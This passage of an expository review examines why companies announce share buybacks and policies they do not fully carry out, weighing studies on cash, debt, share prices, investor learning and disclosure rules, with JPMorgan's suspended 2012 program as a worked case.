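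Companies then changed their wording, as Fiss shows from their annual reports. In 1995 Daimler-Benz called attractive returns for shareholders its primary aim. A year later it wrote that the company's value could grow only if it considered the interests of everyone who contributed to its success, including employees, customers and suppliers. Lufthansa wrote in 1997 of a "harmonious balance" between customers, employees and shareholders. Other companies denied that these interests conflicted. The insurer Württembergische Versicherung explained in 1996 that shareholder value, correctly understood, included secure jobs. Many companies also replaced the English term with *Unternehmenswertsteigerung*, which sounds less like a promise to shareholders alone.

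These changes make decoupling harder to identify. The gap is easy to see when a company called shareholders its primary concern and adopted none of the three practices, but a company that promised a balance can defend almost any practice as part of it. The coders in the 2004 study accepted either term, so they could have counted both kinds of company as having declared a commitment to shareholder value.

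*The Symbolic Management of Strategic Change* (Fiss and Zajac, 2006) examines the language of shareholder value in a sample of German corporations. Companies chose wording that suited their stakeholders' preferences, and some announced changes that they did not implement. The stock market responded positively when a company framed the change to fit its institutional setting. This resembles the American finding that a company's explanation for an incentive plan affected its share price more than whether it used the plan.

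Fiss also reports anecdotes from the business press. In mid-1997, a newswire wrote that the most popular stocks were those of companies that had recently made statements about shareholder value. A year earlier, Thyssen's shares had risen after a magazine claimed that the company was considering a more shareholder-oriented strategy, which suggests that investors could react before the company had announced anything. These anecdotes are weak evidence because the market was at record highs in 1997 and nobody compared these stocks with others.

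Listed companies in neighboring Austria faced the same competing demands, and Meyer found in *Laying a smoke screen* that they responded with deliberately ambiguous language. Such language is even harder to check than a balanced promise, because each audience can read it as it likes.

### Whether practice caught up

German companies later adopted all three practices much more widely, though not always because of their declarations. From 2005, European Union law required all listed companies to use international accounting standards, one of the three practices, in their group accounts, whether or not they had professed shareholder value.

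Stock options spread partly by imitation. *The Adoption of Institutionally Contested Organizational Practices*, a study of large German firms, traces the first adoptions to companies that had been exposed to prestigious places where options were already accepted and had experience with other contested practices. Regulation then made options more legitimate, and other companies followed. Those later adopters may have been copying their peers more than acting on their professed commitment to shareholder value.

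German companies now routinely use value-based performance measures, but mostly for planning and management accounting. Few treat shareholder value as their sole purpose. By the 2004 list's standard, a company that uses these measures has implemented its declaration, but it may not have if the declaration meant putting shareholders before everyone else. In a related problem, which researchers call *means–ends decoupling*, an organization fully carries out a policy that does little to achieve its intended goal.

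Some companies may have changed their practices without announcing it. In *"Shareholder value" without shareholders?*, Martens and Bluhm (2007) noted that the owners of medium-sized German companies strongly distanced themselves from large corporations' talk of shareholder value. They hypothesized that value-based strategies might still reach these companies through their ordinary dealings with lenders. If they are right, a study based on annual reports would miss these companies.

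According to a doctoral thesis by Wiegerling, value-based management lost popularity after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which many people blamed partly on an excessive focus on shareholders. A company that had endorsed shareholder value in 1997 but still had not put it into practice by 2009 was under much less pressure to do so.

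## Unwilling, unable or no longer needing to: why programs go unfinished

A company may leave a buyback unfinished because its managers never intended to carry it out, because it ran short of money, or because the reason for buying disappeared, usually when the share price recovered. The public record looks much the same in all three cases, with most of the authorized shares unbought. But unwilling managers will probably leave the next program unfinished too, while a company that ran out of money in a recession may well complete its next one.

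Westphal and Zajac designed their 2001 study to detect unwilling managers. They accepted that a company might also stop buying back shares because of a price war, a lawsuit, an unexpected research project or a consultant's report, but argued that such events are random and so should not distort the estimated effects of chief executive power and board ties. That is reasonable for a lawsuit but less so for a lasting shortage of cash, which could affect both who runs a company and how many shares it buys back. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, a study of US nonprofits, similarly separate organizations that lack the will to implement a policy from those that lack the capacity.

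### What each explanation predicts

If programs go unfinished mainly because managers don't want to give up control of cash, companies with more *slack*, or money beyond what their operations need, may complete less of their buybacks. Their managers have more cash to keep. Indebted companies may complete more, because interest payments have already taken much of the cash managers would otherwise keep. If managers announced the program to mislead investors, the company's later results should disappoint.

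If companies leave programs unfinished because they lack money, those with little cash or heavy debts should buy back fewer shares, and purchases should drop when credit becomes scarce. If the main cause is a recovering share price, cash and debt should matter little. Companies should buy while their shares are cheap and stop when the price rises, and their later results should be good, since managers were right to think the shares underpriced.

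### Conflicting evidence on cash

Stephens and Weisbach found that companies with higher cash flow bought back more shares, which is consistent with programs going unfinished for lack of money. Westphal and Zajac found the opposite: each extra dollar of cash flow per share was associated with buying 0.2 percentage points less of the available shares per year (standard error 0.1). A company with cash flow one standard deviation ($2.87 a share) above average would buy about 0.6 points less per year, compared with an average of 9 percent. That difference is slightly larger than the estimated effect of the chief executive's power.

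Cash flow per share is a poor guide to slack, however. Westphal and Zajac defined it as income before extraordinary items divided by the number of common shares, which is close to earnings per share. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million, but one has 20 million shares and the other has 100 million. Their cash flow per share would be $5 and $1, and the regression would predict a difference of 0.8 points in their yearly purchases despite their equal earnings. Earnings also leave out what a company must spend on equipment and other investments. Finance researchers usually divide cash flow by a company's assets rather than by its shares, and if Stephens and Weisbach did so, the two studies used different measures.

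Westphal and Zajac also included the quick ratio, which compares cash, securities and money owed by customers with short-term debts and is a better measure of slack. Its coefficient is negative too, but not statistically significant.

The two studies also measured purchases differently. Westphal and Zajac have five yearly observations for every plan, so a plan finished early still needs a value for the remaining years, and they do not say what they entered. If they entered zero, a company that bought everything in the first year would average 20 percent a year, while one that bought 30 percent of the remaining shares every year would average 30 percent and still have a sixth of its program left. Cash-rich companies that finished quickly would then look reluctant to buy. But purchases averaged only 9 percent a year, so few companies can have finished that fast, and the difference in measurement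 could explain only part of the conflict.

More recent work mostly supports Stephens and Weisbach. Vogel (2024), in *Better things to do or doing nothing at all?*, concluded that US companies left programs incomplete because financial difficulties left them with too little cash flow. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani compared companies by how much of their program they completed in the first three months, and found that the fastest buyers had more cash flow relative to total debt than the slowest. That comparison has no controls, and a company can have a high ratio just because it owes little.

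Cash shortages can also come from poor planning. According to *Managerial ability, forecasting quality, and open-market repurchase program completion*, companies completed more of their buybacks when their chief executives were better at managing resources, especially if cash flow was volatile. Managers who misjudge next year's cash flow can announce a program in good faith that the company cannot afford.

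### Debt as a cause and as a result

Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more long-term debt relative to equity bought back slightly more of their authorized shares. The estimate is statistically significant, but a company one standard deviation more indebted would buy only about 0.07 percentage points more a year, or 7,000 shares on an authorization of 10 million.

Buybacks may themselves cause part of even this small effect, because they reduce a company's equity and so raise its ratio of debt to equity. A company with $1 billion of debt and $2 billion of equity has a ratio of 0.5. If it borrows $500 million and spends it on its own shares, it has $1.5 billion of each, and the ratio doubles to 1. Westphal and Zajac measured debt in the year before each year's purchases, but a company that bought heavily in the first year of its plan still enters the second year with a higher ratio.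 If it keeps buying, debt will seem to predict purchases.

The table lists the evidence on both measures, including a British study, *The determinants of implementing and completing share repurchases* (Sodhi and Stojanovic, 2023).

| Study | Companies | More cash flow | More debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens and Weisbach | 450 US programs, 1981–1990 | Bought more | Not reported here |
| Westphal and Zajac | 412 large US companies, 1985–1991 | Bought less | Bought slightly more |
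| Sodhi and Stojanovic | London-listed companies, 1993–2014 | Not reported here | More likely to start, and completed more |
| Choubdaran Varnosfaderani | 10,112 US programs, 2004–2019 | Bought faster | Bought more slowly |

Sodhi and Stojanovic's result agrees with Westphal and Zajac's, but it does not show that managers of companies without debt were protecting their cash. Companies that can borrow easily may both carry more debt and find it easier to pay for a buyback. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani measured debt in the quarter before the announcement, when the program could not yet have raised it, and found a pattern consistent with a shortage of money. Debt is therefore weak evidence that managers were unwilling to complete their programs, and the evidence on cash leans toward the view that companies with more cash buy back more stock.

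### Companies caught by the financial crisis

A shortage of money does not always stop a buyback. Huang (2016), in *Are Open Market Share Repurchase Programs Really Flexible?*, studied US companies that had announced programs before the financial crisis. Some programs were due to end before the recession began in December 2007, and others afterward. Managers could not have foreseen the crisis when they set the end dates, so Huang treated the difference between the two groups as nearly random.

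Companies whose programs were still open were free not to buy more, but they eventually bought an average of 84 percent of the announced amount, up from less than 35 percent by around December 2007. Compared with similar companies whose programs had ended, they reduced capital investment by 1.9 percentage points more and research spending by 9 points more, and cut four more jobs per million dollars of capital. These cuts amounted to between 7 and 15 percent of pre-crisis levels.

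Huang matched companies whose programs were of similar length, and found no such differences when he moved the start of the crisis to December of 2004, 2005 or 2006. There were also none in the 2001 recession, when credit remained available. The main weakness is that companies with a published end date may have felt more committed than those without one. Since 84 percent is an average, some companies may also have stopped for lack of money, as Vogel found. Still, if many companies finished their programs when credit was scarce, a small drop in profits is a poor excuse for a company that barely started.

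### When the share price recovers

Some unfinished buybacks may have succeeded without many purchases. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2016), in *The Share Repurchase Announcement Puzzle*, built a model in which managers know their shares are worth more than the market price. If the shares are very underpriced, the announcement attracts speculators, who investigate, discover the underpricing and buy until the price rises, so the company doesn't need to buy. If the shares are only slightly underpriced, speculators don't bother to investigate, and the company has to spend its own money to convince the market.

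Bhattacharya and Jacobsen studied 7,602 share repurchase announcements made between 1985 and 2012. According to a digest of the study by Rossi (2016), companies that bought no shares in the fiscal year of the announcement had larger abnormal returns and higher trading volume around it than companies that did buy. The non-buyers also tended to be smaller and to have fewer analysts and institutional investors following them, so their shares were more likely to be mispriced.

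But the same companies also have higher trading costs, which makes buying expensive. Large gains on the announcement could equally mean that investors believed a promise managers never meant to keep. Many of the companies started late. About 24 percent bought nothing in the first fiscal year, but only 13 percent had still bought nothing after four years.

Evidence is mixed on whether companies buy back more shares when the price is low. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought more after their share price had fallen. Westphal and Zajac found no significant relationship between purchases and the previous year's stock returns. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani used a 2003 trading scandal at US mutual funds to test whether a low price causes purchases. Investors withdrew money from the funds involved, which then had to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the companies that had issued them.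 Companies more exposed to these sales became more likely to announce buybacks and bought back more shares.

Bonaimé, Hankins and Jordan (2016), in *The cost of financial flexibility*, found nearly the opposite over longer periods. Among 5,498 US companies between 1984 and 2010, share prices were about 13 percent higher in quarters when a company made significant purchases than in quarters when it did not. Companies earned 7.7 percent a year on the shares they bought, but would have earned 9.6 percent if they had spread the same spending evenly over time.

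Companies could well buy during short dips in the share price and still spend the most in prosperous years, when they have more cash and their shares cost more. That would reconcile the findings, but it would weaken the idea that companies stop buying because their shares have become expensive.

### What happened to earnings afterward

Later earnings help separate misleading announcements from justified ones. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani split buyback programs into four equal groups by how much companies had bought back in the first three months, then compared each company's quarterly profit with analysts' average forecast. The benchmark for each was a company in the same industry that had a similar number of analysts and had not announced a buyback. These benchmark companies beat analysts' average forecast in about 51 percent of quarters.

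Companies that had bought least were about 6 percentage points more likely than their benchmarks to beat the forecast in the first year and 5 points more likely in the second, but no more likely in the third and fourth. Companies that had bought most were no more likely than their benchmarks to beat it in the first two years, but about 6 points more likely in each of the next two. The results for revenue forecasts were similar.

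The slowest buyers' later results did not disappoint, which suggests that they had not announced programs to mislead investors. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen's account doesn't fully fit either, since the announcement alone should have corrected the share price, leaving little to surprise analysts later. In Choubdaran Varnosfaderani's proposed explanation, managers consider how long the market will take to see that it has undervalued the company. They can save the money and wait if good results are a few months away, but they buy if the results are years away, because a low share price will do more damage in the meantime.

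The explanation is plausible, but it concerns slow starts more than unfinished programs. Some of the companies that had bought least after three months will have finished later. The sample also leaves out many companies that failed, which are the ones most likely to have run out of money. The results count against unwillingness as the typical reason for a slow start, but a group can do well on average and still include some managers who never meant to buy.

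### Faking it or muddling through

Crilly and colleagues asked managers what they intended, which share purchases and earnings can only suggest. They studied 17 multinational companies that had all adopted policies on corporate social responsibility, such as ethical codes and environmental reporting. Seven carried out their policies consistently, five did so partly and five hardly at all. The researchers grouped the companies by industry and size, then looked for combinations of conditions that distinguished those that followed through.

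Three companies showed a pattern called *evasive decoupling*, or "faking it." Outsiders could not easily check what was happening in them, and managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and cost. The unit responsible for it reported to the communications or corporate relations department. A manager at a mining company admitted, "We give little weight to health, safety and environment considerations." The compliance executive there wanted to do more but could not interest colleagues, because only financial results counted.

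They called the other pattern *emergent decoupling*, or "muddling through." At three other companies, outsiders disagreed about what the company should do, and so did its managers. Headquarters set a policy and left regional or business units to carry it out, with uneven results. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even headquarters staff did not know enough about conditions there. The pattern appeared even in industries where outsiders were well informed, so it did not depend on hiding anything.

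Being able to hide poor practice was not enough to make companies evade their policies. Two food companies could both have hidden it easily. One did little, but the other implemented its policy because its managers saw business opportunities in gaining the trust of suppliers and communities. A bank that had adopted its policy only in 2004 looked like a partial failure at the time of the interviews but improved later, so its shortfall was a result of delay rather than decoupling.

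The two patterns account for just over half of the decoupling in the sample (coverage of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study observed companies over a short period, so it cannot show that managers' disagreements caused poor implementation. Muddling through probably explains few unfinished buybacks, because a small finance department can carry out a buyback, but it matters much more for policies that depend on many departments changing how they work.

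### Finished programs that miss their goal

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked means–ends decoupling, which they consider more common. In means–ends decoupling, organizations implement their policies under pressure for accountability, but often nobody knows whether the policies work. These organizations add ever more complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their core goals.

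Buybacks can miss their goal in this way too. A company may buy every share it announced and issue just as many to employees, so that its share count does not fall. The companies in Huang's study nearly finished their programs at the expense of research, investment and jobs, which resembles the diversion of resources that Bromley and Powell describe. In October 2011, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, James Dimon, apologized for $8 billion of buybacks made earlier that year, saying, "It would have been wiser to wait." Researchers who study only whether companies follow through will count programs like these as successes, but a company under pressure to finish a program may be worse off for doing so.

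### Tests an outsider can apply

Five questions help to distinguish the reasons for an unfinished buyback. The table shows the answer that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Question | Never meant to buy | Ran short of money | Share price recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company assign a budget? | No clear source of funds | Yes, but later cut it | Yes, and left it unspent |
| What did it spend the money on instead? | Acquisitions, expansion or a growing cash reserve | Losses, debts or essential operations | Other investments, dividends or a cash reserve |
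| When did buying stop? | It barely started | When profits fell or credit tightened | When the shares rose |
| Did the company formally withdraw or suspend the program? | Rarely, since that would draw attention | Often, with a reason | Perhaps not, in case the price fell again |
| Did it finish other programs? | Seldom | Yes, in better years | Yes, when its shares stayed cheap |

The question about timing is usually the most informative, because managers who start buying and then stop have at least shown they were willing to spend. By this test the unused incentive plans look like unwillingness, since no company that skipped the first grants made any later. The question about formal withdrawal is the least reliable, because a company in trouble may prefer not to announce a withdrawal and many programs expire without one. For policies other than buybacks, the question about budgets matters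 more, because there may be no purchases to count. At the mining company in Crilly and colleagues' study, managers saw spending on social responsibility as bad for profits and gave the policy few resources.

JPMorgan's next buyback shows how the tests work. In March 2012 the bank's board authorized $15 billion in share buybacks, up to $12 billion of it that year. In May the bank disclosed a loss of at least $2 billion on trades made by its London office. Less than two weeks later, Dimon suspended the program. The bank bought back only about $1.5 billion of shares in 2012, a tenth of the authorization.

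The bank had set yearly amounts and started buying soon after it announced the program, so the program had a budget. It stopped buying abruptly when conditions changed, and Dimon publicly announced the suspension, saying that the bank needed to meet new international capital requirements. The bank kept the money as capital. A recovering share price cannot explain the suspension, because the shares were about a quarter cheaper than when the program was announced. The bank's $8 billion of purchases in 2011 also make it unlikely that Dimon, its chairman and chief executive, had never intended to buy.

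A shortage of means is therefore the best explanation, but cash flow would not have revealed it. JPMorgan earned a record profit of about $21 billion in 2012, so both Stephens and Weisbach's findings and the bank's accounts would have suggested that it could easily afford the program. However, it lacked spare capital under the rules for banks. The tests also do not show how much of the decision was Dimon's own and how much came from regulators, who had to approve the bank's plans for paying out capital.

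## Whether investors learn to discount announcements

US companies buy back somewhat more than half of the shares they announce, so informed investors should reward an announcement less than a certain purchase. In the late 1980s, share prices rose about as much when companies announced incentive plans they never used as when they announced plans they did use, but investors then had little way of knowing how often plans went unused. With buybacks, investors have had decades to learn how often companies fall short. They seem to discount announcements from companies with poor records, though only slightly, and it is much less clear that they have learned to discount buyback announcements as a whole.

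### Discounting a company and discounting a practice

Investors could respond to an unexecuted program by discounting the company's next announcement, or they could conclude that companies in general don't follow through and discount every announcement, including a company's first buyback announcement.

Suppose a fully executed buyback would add 4 percent to a company's value, and a partial one would add proportionally less. If investors expect every company to finish, each announcement raises the share price by 4 percent. If they learn that companies buy back 60 percent of the announced amount on average, they discount announcements in general, and the average gain falls to 2.4 percent. If they also learn that company A usually completes 90 percent and company B 30 percent, A gains 3.6 percent and B gains 1.2 percent. The average is still 2.4 percent, so a researcher who looks only at average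 gains cannot tell whether investors distinguish between companies.

Nobody knows the true value of a completed buyback, so the size of the average stock price gain at announcement doesn't show whether investors discount for programs that won't be completed. A 2 percent gain could mean that investors value a completed buyback at 2 percent and expect every firm to follow through, or that they value it at 4 percent and expect half of firms to do so. Researchers therefore have to look at how the gain changed as evidence of unexecuted programs accumulated.

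### Larger gains while execution fell

In their 2004 paper *The Social Construction of Market Value*, Zajac and Westphal measured how share prices responded to 860 buyback plans announced between 1980 and 1994, using a sample of 463 companies from the 1980 Forbes 500 and Fortune 500 lists. The response was negative until the mid-1980s, then turned positive, and was significantly above normal in the last eight years of the study. The business school where Zajac teaches summarized the paper in Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008).

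Zajac and Westphal attribute the change to a shift in shared beliefs about what companies are for. Under the older "corporate logic", top managers were scarce professionals whose job was to make the company grow, so a buyback looked like an admission that they had run out of good investments. Under agency logic, which stresses the risk that managers will waste spare cash, returning it to shareholders looked like good discipline.

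Over the same period, companies carried out a smaller and smaller share of the plans they announced, yet investors' response to the announcements grew more positive. Zajac and Westphal found a similar pattern for executive incentive plans. If investors had been learning from experience in the ordinary way, their response should have weakened as unexecuted programs accumulated.

The result suggests that the gains did not depend on execution. It is weaker evidence that investors ignored what they knew. Companies did not have to report their purchases under a program until 2004, and the main academic counts of unfinished buybacks appeared in 1998 and 2001, after the data end. An investor in 1992 could have worked out from company accounts that many programs had stalled, but only with considerable effort.

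The turn in the mid-1980s may also have had causes other than a change in beliefs. *Repurchases after Being Well Known as Good News* (Lee, Park and Pearson, 2019) cites research by Dittmar showing that companies in those years often used buybacks to deter takeovers. A buyback by a likely takeover target is good news for its shareholders whatever they think of managers, because it suggests that someone may soon offer a high price for their shares. This could explain a jump in the mid-1980s, but it explains the continued rise into the 1990s less well.

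### Guessing what other investors believe

Westphal and Zajac argue that even a skeptical investor may buy the shares, because other investors will probably respond as they did last time. This idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a beauty contest in 1936. Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2021) quote his remark that investors care less about what an investment is really worth than about "what the market will value it at" in three months or a year.

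Suppose every investor privately thinks a buyback announcement is worth 0.5 percent but believes that the others think it is worth 2 percent. Each will pay up to nearly 2 percent more for the shares, expecting to resell them at that price. The price rises by 2 percent, which seems to confirm that the others were impressed. Further evidence of unexecuted programs might lower everyone's private estimate to 0.2 percent without affecting the price, because the price depends on what investors think the others believe.

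*Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* applies this reasoning to security analysts. Many analysts may have doubts about buyback plans but underestimate how many of their colleagues share them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. They then publish more favorable earnings forecasts and recommendations than their own views justify. Analysts who often talk to one another should make this mistake less, since they are more likely to hear one another's doubts.

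That last point implies that investors need to know one another's opinions, rather than see more evidence about buybacks. Cremers and colleagues give an example from the financial crisis. When the analyst Meredith Whitney downgraded Citigroup, the share price dropped sharply, although the downgrade seemed only to repeat information already in other analysts' reports. One explanation is that investors now knew everyone else had heard the bad news too. Nothing comparable seems to have happened to buybacks. A stalled program at one company is minor news, and few analysts would build a reputation by pointing it out.

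### What a good record is worth

Investors seem to have learned more about individual companies. Bonaimé found that companies with higher completion rates in the past completed more of their next buyback, and their shares gained more when they announced it. The study used programs announced between 1986 and 2004 and left out those with no stated size.

The size of the effect on share prices is uncertain, because it changed between drafts. The abstract of the first version reported that announcement returns were "unrelated to prior completion rates." Greenbackd's *Previous buyback completion rates matter* (2009), an investment blog post, reports that another draft found that companies at the 90th percentile of past completion gained 2.5 percentage points more over three days than companies at the 10th. That gap seems too large, because the average gain for all companies is about 2 percent,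 so companies with poor records would gain almost nothing.

Hsu, Hwang and Lee (2018), in *Managerial Commitment to Open-Market Repurchases and Announcement Returns*, studied 2,644 US buyback announcements, nearly all from 1994 to 2012, by companies that had announced buybacks before. They measured each company's record as the average percentage of announced shares it had bought in its earlier programs. A company that had bought 74.7, 87.3 and 105 percent in its first three programs entered its fourth with a record of 89 percent. They also calculated a version that gives recent programs more weight (one-sixth, two-sixths and three-sixths, from oldest to newest), which raises the same company's record to 94 percent.

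Companies with above-median records gained 1.86 percent over the three days around the announcement, and those with below-median records gained 1.58 percent. Hsu and colleagues describe the 0.28-point difference as significant at the 5 percent level, but its t-statistic of 1.32 corresponds to about 9 percent even on a one-tailed test. Speed mattered somewhat more, as companies that had finished earlier programs quickly gained 1.97 percent and slow ones gained 1.47 percent (t = 2.39). Weighting recent programs more heavily did not improve the predictions, so there is little sign that investors cared mainly about the latest one.

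Comparing companies by their records probably understates how much investors care about those records. The median record in the sample was 97 percent, so the "low" group includes companies that had bought nearly everything they announced. Hsu and colleagues also started from programs that a commercial database listed as completed, which would have excluded most abandoned programs.

Their regression, which avoids the split at the median, implies that a company that had bought all its announced shares would gain 0.45 percentage points more than one that had bought none, with company size, debt, cash and the size of the new program held constant. If investors were fully informed, the difference would be at most about 0.9 points. The average gain was 1.72 percent for companies with an average completion record of 87 percent, so a program certain to be completed would bring a gain of about 2 percent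 if gains are proportional to expected purchases. The British estimate by Andriosopoulos and colleagues was that a perfect record, compared with a record of no purchases, adds at most 47 percentage points to the next program's completion rate, and 0.47 × 2 is about 0.9.

The estimate is half of that, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.9. The data are therefore consistent both with investors making full use of a company's record and with investors ignoring it. Together with Bonaimé's published result, they make it likely that investors apply some discount, but not a large one.

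### Why finishing can lower the share price

In *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases*, Satoru Yamaguchi tested a common belief among managers that the share price will not suffer if they leave a repurchase program unfinished or let it lapse without starting another. The test used Japanese companies' completion announcements, which include the number of shares bought.

Share prices fell significantly when a company announced that its program was complete, unless it announced a new one at the same time. The fall was larger when the company had bought more of the announced shares. Yamaguchi argues that investors infer from a high completion rate that the buying is over and that the company doesn't intend to resume soon. Bargeron and colleagues had found a similar fall among US companies that chose to announce completion.

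These falls are hard to explain if investors respond only to the symbolism of a buyback. Completing a program does nothing to weaken that symbolism, yet the company's shares lose value, so investors must have been pricing in some further buying. But the falls in Japan also give managers a reason not to complete a program without another one ready, because the share price drops at once, while any reward for reliability comes only with the next announcement. Managers can avoid the fall by leaving part of the authorization open, or by announcing the next program before the last one ends, as many American companies do.

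### When an unexecuted program is still good news

Investors need not discount an uncommitted announcement if they can learn something true about the company from it. *Why Do Firms Announce Open-Market Repurchase Programs?* (Oded, 2005) models such a case. An announcement gives a company the option to buy its own shares later, and its managers, who know more than outsiders, will use the option when the shares are cheap. Investors who sell to the company at that point lose money. Investors anticipate this loss, so they pay a little less for the shares as soon as the company announces. If all companies were alike, this immediate cost would cancel out the later trading gains, and announcements would not raise share prices.

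Oded then assumes that good companies earn more from the option than bad ones. If the immediate cost is 1 percent of a company's value, and later trading earns a good company 1 percent but a bad one only 0.4 percent, a good company breaks even by announcing and a bad one loses 0.6 percent. Only good companies then announce, so investors are right to raise the price, whether or not the company later buys a share. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen reach the same conclusion with a model in which the announcement makes speculators look at an underpriced company.

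Oded's model requires the bad company to care about the later loss, but a chief executive who is about to exercise stock options may not. *Share repurchases as a potential tool to mislead investors* looked for such cases among US buybacks and identified a group of suspect companies, whose managers tended to hold more stock options. Their share prices rose on the announcement by about as much as other companies' did, so investors had not spotted them in advance. They then bought back less stock, and their performance did not improve as it usually did after a buyback. The results suggest, however, that only a limited number of managers behaved this way.

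For most companies, a low buyback completion rate was not bad news for shareholders. Manconi, Peyer and Vermaelen (2019), in *Are Buybacks Good for Long-Term Shareholder Value?*, examined 9,034 buyback announcements in 31 countries outside the United States between 1998 and 2010. Companies that completed more of their programs had lower returns in the following years, and the relationship is statistically significant once US programs are included. Manconi and colleagues suggest that managers stop buying once the share price has recovered. They also found higher completion where undervalued shares were less of a reason for buybacks, for example in countries where stock options were a more common part of pay.

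This fits the finding that the slowest US buyers later beat analysts' forecasts. Bargeron and colleagues also found that, on average, US share prices kept pace with the market between a program's authorization and the announcement of its completion. If the initial gain had reflected only passing enthusiasm, some of it should have disappeared during that time. But their result covers programs that had a completion date, so it provides little evidence about programs that companies never finished.

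Models of this kind explain why a positive response can last, but not why the response would have been negative in the early 1980s, since nothing in Oded's account changes in the middle of that decade. Zajac and Westphal's account explains the change, but a response based purely on shared belief should not leave investors who kept their shares better off.

### Whether average gains have fallen

If investors had learned to discount announcements, the average gain on announcement should have fallen for all companies, including those with no record, and fallen more for open-market programs than for binding tender offers. Lee and colleagues measured the gains for 11,795 US open-market programs announced between 1994 and 2014. The table shows average abnormal returns in percent, measured over the longer periods against companies of similar size, industry and valuation.

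| Announced in | Year before the announcement | Five days around it | Three years after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | −13.25 | 2.00 | 20.06 |
| 2002–2006 | −6.06 | 1.19 | 2.35 |
| 2007–2014 | −6.14 | 1.24 | 13.88 |

The gain around the announcement fell by about 40 percent after 2001. Investors who had just learned that companies buy only 60 percent of what they announce might apply a discount of that size, but the announcements had also changed. Between 1994 and 2001, the shares of companies announcing buybacks had trailed those of similar companies by an average of 13 percentage points over the previous year, which made it plausible that they were underpriced. After 2001 the gap was half as large, and in 2002–2006 the shares had risen by an average of 14 percent in the year before the announcement. Lee and colleagues conclude that underpricing had become a less important motive for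 buybacks and that executives' own interests, such as the value of their stock-based pay, had become more important.

Buybacks had also become routine. Chen and Obizhaeva report that S&P 500 companies spent $127 billion on them in 2002 and $589 billion in 2007. An announcement that investors expect moves the price less. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies gained about 3 percent on their first announcement, 2 percent on their second and 1 percent on their third. The drop from one announcement to the next is much larger than the estimated effect of a poor record, so most of it probably has a cause other than distrust. Companies that make frequent announcements also tend to be large and stable, and investors already know a great deal about them.

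The growing share of repeat announcers explains little of the fall in gains after 2001. They made up 5 percent of the companies announcing buybacks in 1994 and more than half in several later years. But their gains differed from other companies' by no more than half a percentage point in any of the three periods, so the shift could account for at most about a quarter of the decline.

Long-run returns support the same conclusion. Fu and Huang (2015), in *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings*, studied 14,309 US buybacks and found that share prices outperformed in the three years after announcements up to 2002 but not after later ones. Lee and colleagues found a partial recovery after 2006. Fu and Huang attribute the change to a more efficient market, with more institutional investors, cheaper trading and better disclosure, and to companies making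 less use of buybacks to exploit mispricing. The gain on the announcement also shrank, which suggests that an announcement contained less good news than before. If investors had only become quicker to recognize good news, that gain should have grown as the later gains disappeared.

The timing also doesn't fit a discount learned from records of purchases. Companies began to report their purchases in 2004, so distrust based on those reports should have reduced announcement gains further in 2007–2014, but the gains stayed at about 1.2 percent. There is no clear decline outside the United States. Manconi and colleagues found that long-run returns had held up, and in the British estimates they collected, for periods from 1985 to 2006, the average announcement gain ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 percent with no obvious trend.

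Investors may therefore have applied a modest general discount to buyback announcements since 2001, but changes in why and how often companies announce buybacks explain the same figures at least as well. A better test would compare the gains from open-market programs and tender offers over time, because distrust of uncommitted announcements should affect only open-market programs, while a change in investors' general opinion of buybacks should affect both.

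### What investors would need in order to learn

To discount a company's announcements, investors need a record of what it did after earlier ones. Of the 7,673 US programs in Hsu and colleagues' initial sample, 3,116 were the company's first, so about two-fifths of the announcements had no such record. For those, investors have to rely on indirect evidence. *Executive compensation and the credibility of share buyback announcements* (Ahmed, Taffler and Tosun, 2025) proposes executives' pay arrangements, which show what managers stand to gain from a higher share price. A record can also be informative beyond buybacks, since companies that complete more of their programs also produce more reliable accounts, according to *The relationship between stock repurchase completion rates, firm reputation and financial reporting*.

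Investors' skepticism about a company's next announcement deters an empty one now only if the later loss exceeds the current gain. For a company worth $5 billion, the average announcement gain of 1.72 percent is $86 million. According to Hsu and colleagues' regression, buying nothing instead of everything it announced would reduce the company's next gain by about $23 million. A company that cared only about announcement gains could therefore announce repeatedly, buy nothing and still gain overall. This calculation extrapolates beyond most of the data, since few companies in the sample had bought nothing, and investors might well react more harshly to a long run of empty announcements. But a chief executive who expects to leave within a few years has even less reason to worry about the next announcement.

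Investors also learn faster when being fooled is expensive and obvious. Klement compares buybacks with dividends in *Buyback talk is cheap*, a commentary for investors. Shareholders notice when a promised dividend doesn't arrive, but they see nothing missing from their accounts when a company doesn't buy back shares. The loss is also small. Someone who paid 2 percent too much for $10,000 of shares has lost $200, while ordinary price movements can easily change the value of those shares by $2,000 in a year.

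Professional investors who follow a company for years are better placed to notice when it doesn't complete its programs. Vogel found that algorithmic traders, institutional investors and analysts avoided US companies with incomplete programs over the long term, even though the shortfall usually came from weak cash flow rather than bad faith. Some companies also act as if their record could hurt them. Bonaimé found that companies with low past completion rates were more likely to make their next buyback an accelerated repurchase, a method that doesn't require investors to trust them to follow through.

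## What disclosure rules and outside scrutiny change

Since 2004, US securities rules have given investors a regular record of what companies do after they announce a buyback. Companies seem to have completed more of their programs since then, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the rules and how much from companies buying more shares.

### The rule that took effect in December 2003

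Before 2004, a company listed on a major US exchange had to announce that its board had authorized a buyback, but it did not have to give the number of shares or an end date, or report its purchases later. The ban on manipulative trading did little to fill the gap because it covers purchases but not announcements, as Simkovic explains in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*. Companies also protected themselves by stating that any purchases would depend on market conditions. After the stock market crash of October 1987, many companies announced large buybacks and then reassured credit rating agencies that they did not intend to complete them. The SEC had encouraged companies to buy back shares during the crash to calm investors.

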